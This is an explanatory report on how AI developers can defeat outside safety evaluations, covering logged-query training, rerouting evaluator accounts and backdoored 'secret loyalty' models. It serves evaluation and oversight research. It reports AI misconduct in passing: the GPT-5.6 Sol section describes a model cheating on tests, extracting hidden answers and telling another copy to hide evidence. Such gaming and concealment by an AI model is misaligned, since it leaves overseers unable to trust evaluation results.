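There is no public evidence that a developer has trained on a safety evaluator's private queries. The documented cases concern tests of general ability. Safety tests are still a concern because developers have the same opportunity there, and a false result has worse consequences.

In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score. Suppose the 300 questions are about virology, and the evaluator will issue a warning if the model gets more than half of them right. The model would normally answer 60% correctly. The developer trains it to refuse or fail the 150 questions in the logs, and its success rate on those falls to 5%. Its overall score drops to 32.5%, below the threshold, but a criminal with a new question still has a 60% chance of getting a correct answer.

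Tests of behaviour have a further weakness, because the situations evaluators invent for them tend to have features in common, such as made-up company names or an implausibly easy chance to cheat. To check whether a model deceives its users, for example, an evaluator may place it in a fictional company where lying would help it finish a task. A model trained on recordings of such tests could learn to be honest when those common features are present and behave as before everywhere else.

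Models respond to what they believe a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents on long tasks reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring shifted the results substantially, and a false description shifted them the other way. A model trained on an evaluator's recorded tests could learn what those tests measure, though the study did not examine whether this happens.

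In the same study, all six models did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real use, which complicates the fear that models behave better when tested. The gap was largest for models that often misidentified the test's purpose. If a developer trained such a model on recorded tests, its score could rise because it had learned what the evaluator wanted, with no change in how it treats real users.

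Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether a model has improved or only its score has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as intended, while it is "hard to tell" whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Publishing a secret test in full would ruin it, but METR described its methods in its report on the breach without giving its prompts. Developers could also disclose which safety tests their staff ran while a model was in training, and how often, without revealing the questions.

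### Fixing the fault or fitting the test

Developers can reasonably respond to much of this by pointing out that people test models to fix the problems they find. If an evaluator discovers that a model gives dangerous advice and the developer trains it to stop, the next score should improve.

The fix is real if it also works in cases that the developer did not use to make it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, checked for this in a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme. They built AI agents that each tried to train a model out of one failing, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU, and kept adjusting the method to improve the model's results on public safety benchmarks.

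The researchers then tried the best methods on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over across ten kinds of failure, and the models largely kept their general abilities. So tuning on a safety test can produce a real improvement, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. Such tuning is also cheap, and a developer that skipped the later checks would have a better score without knowing whether the model was safer.

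An evaluator can measure how much of a fix carries over to new questions. Suppose the evaluator gives the developer 150 questions that revealed a fault, and the model's rate of safe answers to them rises from 60% to 95%. Someone who has not seen the developer's fix then writes 150 new questions of the same difficulty, and the old version also scores 60% on these. If the new version scores 81% on them, 21 of the 35 points, or 60% of the gain, have carried over. With 150 questions, the 81% has a margin of error of about six points. In the example that opened this section, none of the gain carried over.

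New questions in the old format are too easy a test for behavioural faults, because the model may have learned to recognise the format. The evaluator should also vary the setting and the length of the conversation, and look at ordinary use where it can. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The evaluator should also include harmless requests, in case the developer's fix makes the model refuse too much.

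An evaluator who expects to share examples with the developer should divide the test before sending any of it and hold back one part for the retest. Under ordinary API terms, the retest puts that part in the developer's logs too, so the evaluator can rely on it only once.

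## What a developer can do once it recognises an evaluator

If a developer can tell which requests come from an evaluator, it can change what the evaluator sees while the testing is still going on. It can also exploit what it knows about the tests later, in its next model.

### Recognising the evaluator

On a private pre-release API, the key identifies the evaluator. An evaluator also identifies itself if it opens a public account in its own name or pays with its own card. In other cases, the developer has to infer who is asking. The network address may belong to the evaluator's office. An account that is inactive for months and then sends thousands of requests in the week after a launch looks like a test run. The subject matter is another clue, since few customers ask about virology, malware and deception within a few hours.

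Anthropic's work against distillation suggests how far such inference can go. The companies it accused had bought access through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and says it used metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans.

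Those campaigns ranged from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic could study the prompts and compare findings with other companies. An evaluator with 300 questions gives the developer much less evidence, especially if it uses a pseudonymous account. But only a few organisations test frontier models, and their specialities are public, so the developer has few candidates to consider.

Metadata can also reveal what the evaluator is investigating. Suppose an evaluator tested a model in March and the developer released it in April. In May, the evaluator's account sends 400 requests to the public model and 400 to the March checkpoint, which the developer has kept available to it. The requests arrive in pairs, with the two in each pair a second apart and equal in length. Even under zero data retention, the developer's usage records include the model, time and length of every request, so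 anyone who reads them can see that the evaluator is comparing the two versions. The evaluator probably suspects that the developer changed the model after the test. Shuffling the requests and varying their length would make the pattern harder to see, but 400 requests to an outdated checkpoint would still look odd.

### Serving a different version

Once the developer knows which account the evaluator uses, it can send that account's requests to a different version of the model. A biosecurity evaluator might get a copy trained to fail virology questions, while everyone else gets a version that answers 60% of them correctly.

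Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice of violation that Bucknall and colleagues quote, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. These inputs closely tracked the official test procedure. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

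The EPA issued that notice on 18 September 2015. A second notice, in November, covered cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the standard. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Volkswagen needed software to detect emissions tests because its cars were in other people's hands. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, AI developers usually know about every test and control the system throughout, so they could get the same result without detecting anything. A single rule that sends requests from the evaluator's API key to another model would be enough. Outsiders would also find this rule harder to discover than Volkswagen's software, which was in every affected car and whose effect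 on the exhaust anyone with the right equipment could measure on an ordinary road. A routing rule sits on the developer's own servers, and the developer can delete it when the test ends. Unless the evaluator can verify which model answered, it may never learn that its requests were rerouted.

The best-known case of an AI developer having one version tested and releasing another is Meta's Llama 4, in April 2025. Meta submitted a variant of its Maverick model to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that Meta had optimised this variant for conversation and that it was not the version available to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the variant's contests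 for inspection, added the public version to the site and changed its rules. The public version then ranked below several older models.

Meta sent the model to the Arena itself, so it did not have to recognise an evaluator. It partly disclosed the variant by including the word "Experimental" in the name, but people who saw the ranking could easily assume that it applied to the model they could download. Meta also had 43 private versions to choose from, by Singh and colleagues' count, including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

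### Changing the treatment of one account

The developer can also change the safeguards around the model without changing the model itself. Developers already do this openly when they give some evaluators models with reduced safeguards. A developer could secretly use the same controls to make the model refuse dangerous requests from an evaluator more often than it would from a paying customer.

Uber treated city inspectors in this way. It began operating without permits in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014. On 5 December, a city official booked four rides through the app, and all four drivers cancelled. Uber was using a tool called Greyball, which drew on data from the app to identify officials and limit their use of the service. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 riders' accounts, 16 of which the city identified as belonging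 to officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks.

Greyball was part of Uber's programme for excluding people it thought were misusing or targeting its service, and Uber's general counsel had approved it. An AI developer could likewise restrict a biosecurity evaluator's account and call this routine enforcement against misuse.

The official reported the four cancellations in an affidavit that the city filed in court. Greyball stayed secret until The New York Times exposed it in March 2017, more than two years later. An evaluator may likewise notice that something is wrong long before anyone can explain it.

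Portland then checked whether ride companies had continued to evade inspections. Officers inspected some cars by hailing them through the app, which would let a company recognise the officers and send its best drivers. They inspected others by walking up to cars waiting at the airport, where the app gave no warning. The two sets of results did not differ markedly, although the Portland Bureau of Transportation cautioned that it is hard to prove a negative. Portland did not fine or otherwise penalise Uber, according to Fortune (2017). An AI evaluator could similarly compare the results from its named account with those from an ordinary customer's account.

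A developer's recognition of an evaluator is separate from evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model has to infer this from the text it receives, but the developer has account records and can act on them even if every prompt looks like ordinary use. More realistic prompts may therefore make a test harder for the model to recognise without hiding the evaluator from the developer. An anonymous account may hide the evaluator, but the model may still recognise the test from the prompts. Volkswagen's software worked more like an aware model, since it detected the test conditions from inside the car, whereas Uber relied on its records of riders. A developer that recognises an evaluator could also add a hidden instruction telling the model what the test is for, which Hsu and Arnesen found can shift the model's behaviour.

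### Removing evidence, preparing a rebuttal and releasing early

A company that knows where investigators look can clean up those places first. Meta did this in Japan, according to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation published in Carrier Management (2025). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people used to find scam ads in its Ad Library, a searchable collection of ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

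Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that the company meant to mislead anyone. Identity Week quoted him as saying that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He has a point, because the staff deleted the ads from Meta's platforms as well as the library. But a scam that didn't match the popular searches could stay up, so regulators who relied on those searches would underestimate how many remained. An AI developer could similarly fix only the faults that an evaluator's prompts reveal. It could also delete the training records that would show how a fault arose.

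A developer that has read an evaluator's transcripts can guess what the report will conclude. It can prepare a rebuttal, perhaps with a more flattering test of its own to publish on the same day, or release the model before the evaluator has finished. Documented cases of either are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that they are rare, because both look like ordinary business from outside. Proof would require internal messages showing that staff acted on what they had seen of the tests. A rebuttal can also be correct, and a careful evaluator will want to hear it before publishing. The process is unfair if the developer has had three weeks to study the evidence and the evaluator gets an afternoon to answer the rebuttal.

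### Audits that the audited party can manipulate

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem in audits of automated decisions, such as loan approvals, where a company may show the auditor fairer decisions than its customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can reach the system only through an interface that the company provides for audits. The company knows the auditor's questions and how the auditor will measure fairness, so it can answer with any model that passes, even if it uses a different one for customers. The auditor has nothing to compare the answers with and cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, so the audit shows only that the interface complies.

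An auditor is in a better position if it knows roughly what honest answers look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call this knowledge the auditor's prior. They define it as the set H_a of models that the auditor could reasonably expect to see. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups in the share of favourable decisions:

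μ(h) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0).

Here h is the model, X is a person's case and A is the person's group. F is the set of fair models, for which μ(h) = 0. The company uses a model h_p for its customers but shows the auditor answers from h_m. The auditor cannot see h_p, so it checks whether h_m is in F, which would make the company look fair, and in H_a, which would make the company look honest.

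If the company knows H_a, it can always pass both checks by choosing h_m from H_a ∩ F, the models that are fair and also plausible to the auditor. The proof assumes only that at least one such model exists.

The same reasoning applies to the biosecurity test. Suppose the evaluator has seen the model's general biology results and expects it to score between 40% and 75% on the virology questions. The evaluator will issue a warning if the score is above 50%. A developer that knows these numbers can make the model score 45% for that account, which looks both safe and believable.

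The auditor therefore has to keep its prior secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest using a private collection of cases with known correct answers as its prior. The company's best strategy is then to change as few of its real answers as possible to make them look fair. The auditor accuses it of cheating if the altered answers contain too many errors. This works only if the company has to introduce errors to look fair. If the auditor's correct answers show no gap between the groups, the changes bring the company's answers closer to the correct ones, and the auditor cannot catch it.

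The team tried this on US census data, where models predicted who had a job, and on photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 shrank the hidden gap to zero in only one of the four set-ups, where the task was to say whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Good models seldom get that wrong, so the auditor could treat a few errors as suspicious. Honest frontier models give much more varied answers to open-ended questions, which presumably leaves a dishonest developer more room to hide a gap.

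The researchers produced the altered answers with existing methods for making a model fairer. A dishonest company could apply such a method to the auditor's cases and leave its decisions about customers unchanged.

These results concern yes-or-no decisions and a measure of fairness that is unusually easy to manipulate. They also assume the worst case, in which the company recognises every audit question and receives them all at once. The assumption about recognition holds when an evaluator uses a key issued by the developer. An evaluator that sends its questions one at a time can at least adapt later questions to earlier answers.

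### When the company's leaders are the suspects

Company leaders may have stronger reasons to interfere with a test if it concerns their own conduct. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One of their concerns is secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company.

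In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to plant such a loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. They expected this to become much easier as AI systems took over AI development, because an executive could have those systems do the work, and each disloyal generation could then make the next one disloyal too.

Testing for such a loyalty may warn the leader it serves. The argument assumes that the test questions pass through systems the leader can access, that the useful questions reveal that the evaluator suspects the loyalty, that the leader learns of those questions, and that the leader can then defeat the test.

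The first premise holds when evaluators use a developer-hosted API or work on company laptops, but not when they run a copy of the weights on machines outside the company's control.

There is some experimental evidence that useful questions reveal what the evaluator suspects. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged extreme action, such as violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

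The researchers then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's answer. They made 30 attempts with each method on each model. If the auditor did not know whom the model served, every attempt failed, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model's size. The original Qwen models produced no false alarms.

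A rate of 17% is five successes in 30 attempts, so an auditor who knows whom to ask about could find this loyalty by asking repeatedly. But such direct questions would also alert the suspect, and they succeeded in at most 3% of attempts when the researchers mixed the loyalty training with more harmless data.

An evaluator can partly hide its suspicion by asking the same questions about many people. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other names as a check on their own results, in a test where the auditor also knew the trigger. The model showed loyalty to the real politician in 18% of attempts and to the others in 4% to 8%. With a hundred names, the developer might not know which person the evaluator suspected, but it would still see that someone was testing for secret loyalties.

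The leader also has to find out about the questions. Zero data retention may prevent that, and an employee who did see the questions might keep quiet. But a leader who had planted a loyalty would have good reason to set up an automatic alert for mentions of their own name.

A warned leader could defeat questions sent through the API by having the evaluator's account switched to a clean version of the model. Checking the training data is harder to defeat this way. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they were. It picked out examples of the loyalty training even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up a larger share. If evaluators asked for the training data of every new model, the request would not single out any one person.

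Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to have the training data, the model's internals and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. They also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places straight after training, so that later tampering would show. If a company refuses outsiders this access, they propose that internal teams carry out the deeper audit, but those teams work for the suspect if the suspect runs the company.

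An evaluator can take its findings straight to the board or a regulator, which makes them harder for the leader to suppress. But the evaluator's first question may have warned the leader, who may then have swapped the model before the evaluator could find anything. A board or regulator could help more by ordering the company, before the test, to preserve the weights, training data and logs. If the leader controls the board, the order would have to come from the regulator.

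Another reply is that leaders who expect scrutiny may never plant a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Safeguards could then prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could remove them. On this view, it helps if leaders know that evaluators test for secret loyalties.

Volkswagen and Uber both expected official scrutiny and evaded it, which is a discouraging precedent. But Volkswagen knew the test procedure in detail, and Uber knew which accounts belonged to officials. A leader would find it harder to prepare if they knew that loyalty tests were coming, but not when, from which account or about whom.

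## Who sets the dates, the quota and the next invitation

A developer that hosts a test can affect its outcome without reading a prompt or changing the model. It decides when the evaluator's key becomes active, which checkpoint the key gives access to and how many tokens the account can use per minute. It also sets the testing window, the period when the evaluator has access before a release or other decision. It can suspend the account before the window closes, and afterwards it decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

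Developers have ordinary reasons for most of these decisions. Training finishes late, servers are scarce and the marketing department has already chosen a launch date. Outsiders may be unable to tell a rushed release from a deliberate attempt to keep the testing shallow.

### One week at two speeds

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator seven days, and the evaluator wants an AI agent to attempt each of 200 tasks five times, using a million tokens per attempt. The evaluator would need 200 × 5 × 1,000,000 = 1 billion tokens. These numbers are illustrative.

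| | At 2 million tokens a minute | At 100,000 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| First pass through the tasks | 8 hours 20 minutes | 6 days 22 hours 40 minutes |
| Time left in the week | 6 days 15 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Repeating the 10% of runs that crashed | 50 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

At the higher rate, the evaluator can read the transcripts, write new tasks to investigate anything odd and still repeat the whole test. At the lower rate, it can't replace the crashed runs, so it would have to plan a smaller test from the start, perhaps with one attempt per task. If the model succeeds about 60% of the time and we treat every run as independent, a single attempt per task widens the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

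An evaluator can work out the rate it needs before signing anything. If a full pass takes *N* tokens, the evaluator wants *p* passes, the window is *W* minutes long and the last *a* minutes are for reading and writing, the account needs at least

*r* = *pN* / (*W* − *a*)

tokens a minute. For two passes and two days of reading in the example, that is 2 billion divided by 7,200, or about 280,000 tokens a minute.

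A suspension does more harm when the quota is tight. At 100,000 tokens a minute, an evaluator who loses one day loses 144 of the 1,000 planned runs and has no spare time to make them up. Biosecurity and cybersecurity evaluators are the most likely to be suspended, since their prompts tend to set off the misuse classifiers. Public cases of a developer suspending or throttling an evaluator in the middle of a test are hard to find. An evaluator can still ask for the name of someone who can restore the account within hours, and for an extra day of access for each day lost.

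### Ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The most detailed public record of such a window is METR's log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day it got access to the model's visible reasoning, but without zero data retention, and sent OpenAI questions about the model's training. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November and told METR the next day to treat the second checkpoint as final.

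On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after this warning, when eight of the ten days had already passed, and on 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review.

Nothing in the log suggests that OpenAI caused the delay on purpose, and a developer that wanted a misleading result could have kept quiet about the bug. But METR could finish only because it could rerun many tests quickly. It allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, partly because the interface lacked a setting that would have let METR's software use tokens more efficiently. METR's check for cheating covered 385 runs on its two main sets of tasks. If each had used its full budget, they would have needed about 12.3 billion tokens, which would take a little over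 four days at 2 million tokens a minute and 86 days at 100,000. Many runs presumably ended well below the limit.

METR found that the model improved only modestly when given more than 5 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator with a small quota could stop there and save most of the tokens, but METR learned where the gains tailed off only by trying a larger budget. METR also didn't manage a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own agent software, and it searched for signs of deliberate underperformance in only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning.

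### Testing times on record

Evaluators' reports often leave out how long the evaluators had to test. The table draws mainly on METR's reports. The GPT-4.5 entry comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of a METR post, the o3 entry from TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and the GPT-5 entry from METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The Claude Sonnet 4.5 entry, the only one that includes a government institute, comes from Charnock and colleagues.

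| Model and date of report or release | Evaluator | Time | Version and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access began a week before release | An earlier checkpoint, with some technical context from OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "A relatively short time" | METR used only simple agent software |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Before release | METR reviewed the model's reasoning; OpenAI answered a checklist of assurances |
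| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research; UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to draft report | Two checkpoints; visible reasoning without zero data retention; OpenAI approved the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No number of days in METR's summary | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version; OpenAI approved the post |
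| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API access before release; Anthropic could review and edit the summary |

METR had ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5, which is better than a week, but it still called the evaluation preliminary. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Some evaluators have had longer to test a company's safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Another METR employee and a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reported the results in March and October 2026, and both tests found new vulnerabilities.

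The short test of o3 attracted press attention in April 2025. METR said it expected that the model could score higher than the published result if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reported that METR had spent less time on o3 than on OpenAI's earlier flagship, o1. The article linked this to reports, including one in the Financial Times, that OpenAI was rushing outside evaluations because of competition. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

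Outside testing adds less when a developer shortens it, because the evaluator can find only what shows up quickly. The developer can still be right that a release is safe if its own tests are good enough.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

More time does not always produce a usable result. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol by the standards of a remote test. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and updated its answers to questions METR had asked in an earlier risk assessment.

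METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that it completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated too often for METR to measure its time horizon. In one case it hid code to reveal the task's secret tests in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

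The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. A higher rate limit would have produced more runs of the same kind. METR would have needed time to repair the tasks and access to the same model versions to rerun them. An evaluator can keep testing the public model after release, but usually without access to the raw chain of thought.

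METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Because the measurement had failed, METR depended more on OpenAI's own evidence.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of it, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. It said an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

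METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was for confidential information, not conclusions about safety. METR says it didn't change any conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

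### Minimum times and advance notice

A rule could stop developers from cutting the window short. Drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI included one, and industry resisted it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to a duty to give evaluators "sufficient time", engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It argues that this goes far beyond the current norm of giving selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It favours having the Code recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which pay people who report faults.

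The paper opposed a flexible standard, so it would presumably object even more to a fixed number of days. Its general complaint, that detailed rules lock in today's methods, has some merit, because a week may be ample for a minor update and far too short for a new kind of agent. But scrutiny after release can't inform the decision to release. Another complaint is that outsiders waste the time they get. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled someone at an AI company saying that external evaluators are "very slow" and that the company is far better at drawing out its models' abilities.

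*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a fixed minimum testing period that would start well before release. The developer would file a hash of each new checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days, it could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to surface, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when a model keeps memories over a long period. Training could continue during the wait, since a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early for a specific purpose.

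The hash would make it harder for a developer to switch checkpoints partway through a test. An outside evaluator would benefit from the wait only if it had enough access during those days. At 20,000 tokens a minute, it could use 288 million tokens in ten days, less than a third of the total for the test in the first example. A minimum number of days therefore needs to come with a minimum quota.

Longer, scheduled windows also give the developer notice. A developer that issues the key always knows roughly when testing will start, and it can prepare by choosing a flattering checkpoint or tightening a filter. Some preparation is useful, such as fixing a bug that would have spoiled the results. For a test of the model's abilities, notice does little harm if the evaluator can confirm that it is testing the version the developer will use.

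Advance notice does more damage when a test examines the company's conduct. If an evaluator wants to measure how quickly staff respond when a monitor flags a misbehaving agent, a company that knows the test will run for three weeks in October can put extra reviewers on duty then. Portland's inspectors avoided a similar problem by walking up to cars at the airport instead of booking them. To do the same, an AI evaluator would need standing access, so that the developer could not tell an ordinary day from a test. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by evaluators inside the company.

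### Whether the evaluator is invited back

If access is voluntary, an evaluator knows that the developer can stop offering it. The evaluator may therefore worry about losing access to the next model after publishing an unwelcome report, even if the developer makes no threat and isn't annoyed.

METR's history shows how access can lapse. It tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, and AI Lab Watch later reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. There is no sign that METR had displeased anyone. METR said at the time that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments, so no company had to explain why the tests had stopped.

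METR produced 12 of the 15 entries on the same list in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. It could buy the tokens itself, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it cannot use donations to buy access to an unreleased model.

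METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

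The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company started the process and left. If five companies join such an exercise and the two with serious problems withdraw, the public report may be accurate but cover only the three companies in good order. The terms of METR's pilot allowed this, though nothing indicates that it happened.

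METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work relies on good relationships with companies. Those relationships also affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

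METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It may well be right, since a careful author would also leave out a claim that is weak and irrelevant. The decision to avoid comparisons is harder to defend. A government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which had the weakest safeguards, and a report can omit that even if everything in it is accurate. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

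METR's later work is some evidence that it will criticise a company it depends on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

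The terms have also improved. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bak-Coleman points out that one of the evaluators was also in talks with Anthropic about a job, and argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on evaluators.

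METR can also risk a dispute with a developer more easily than most evaluators. It has money, works with several developers and has a president who has testified to the US Senate, so a company that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A new evaluator with only one developer's model to test has far more to lose, and outsiders might never notice if its invitations stopped.

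## Testing through the developer's API while revealing as little as possible

An evaluator that has to use the developer's servers can't keep its tests completely secret, but it can limit how many questions the developer receives, how long the developer keeps them and how easily staff can tell who sent them. Before sending any requests, the evaluator decides which questions it is willing to expose.

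### Sorting the questions

ARC Prize has the best-documented system for this. ARC Prize divides its puzzles into three sets:

| Set | Who receives the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose APIs it tests | Ranking commercial frontier models |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Final scores in ARC Prize's own contest |

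The semi-private set is a compromise. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage", but ARC Prize runs that set without internet access, so it can't use it to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's rules required zero data retention from every company it tests through an API. ARC Prize still assumes that some semi-private tasks will leak over time, so it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It leaves web search off because a search could send a task to other sites. It also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback, which limits their chances to tune a model on the scores. It accepts commercial APIs only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month,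 reasoning that a company with many paying customers has to make its models good at more than one test.

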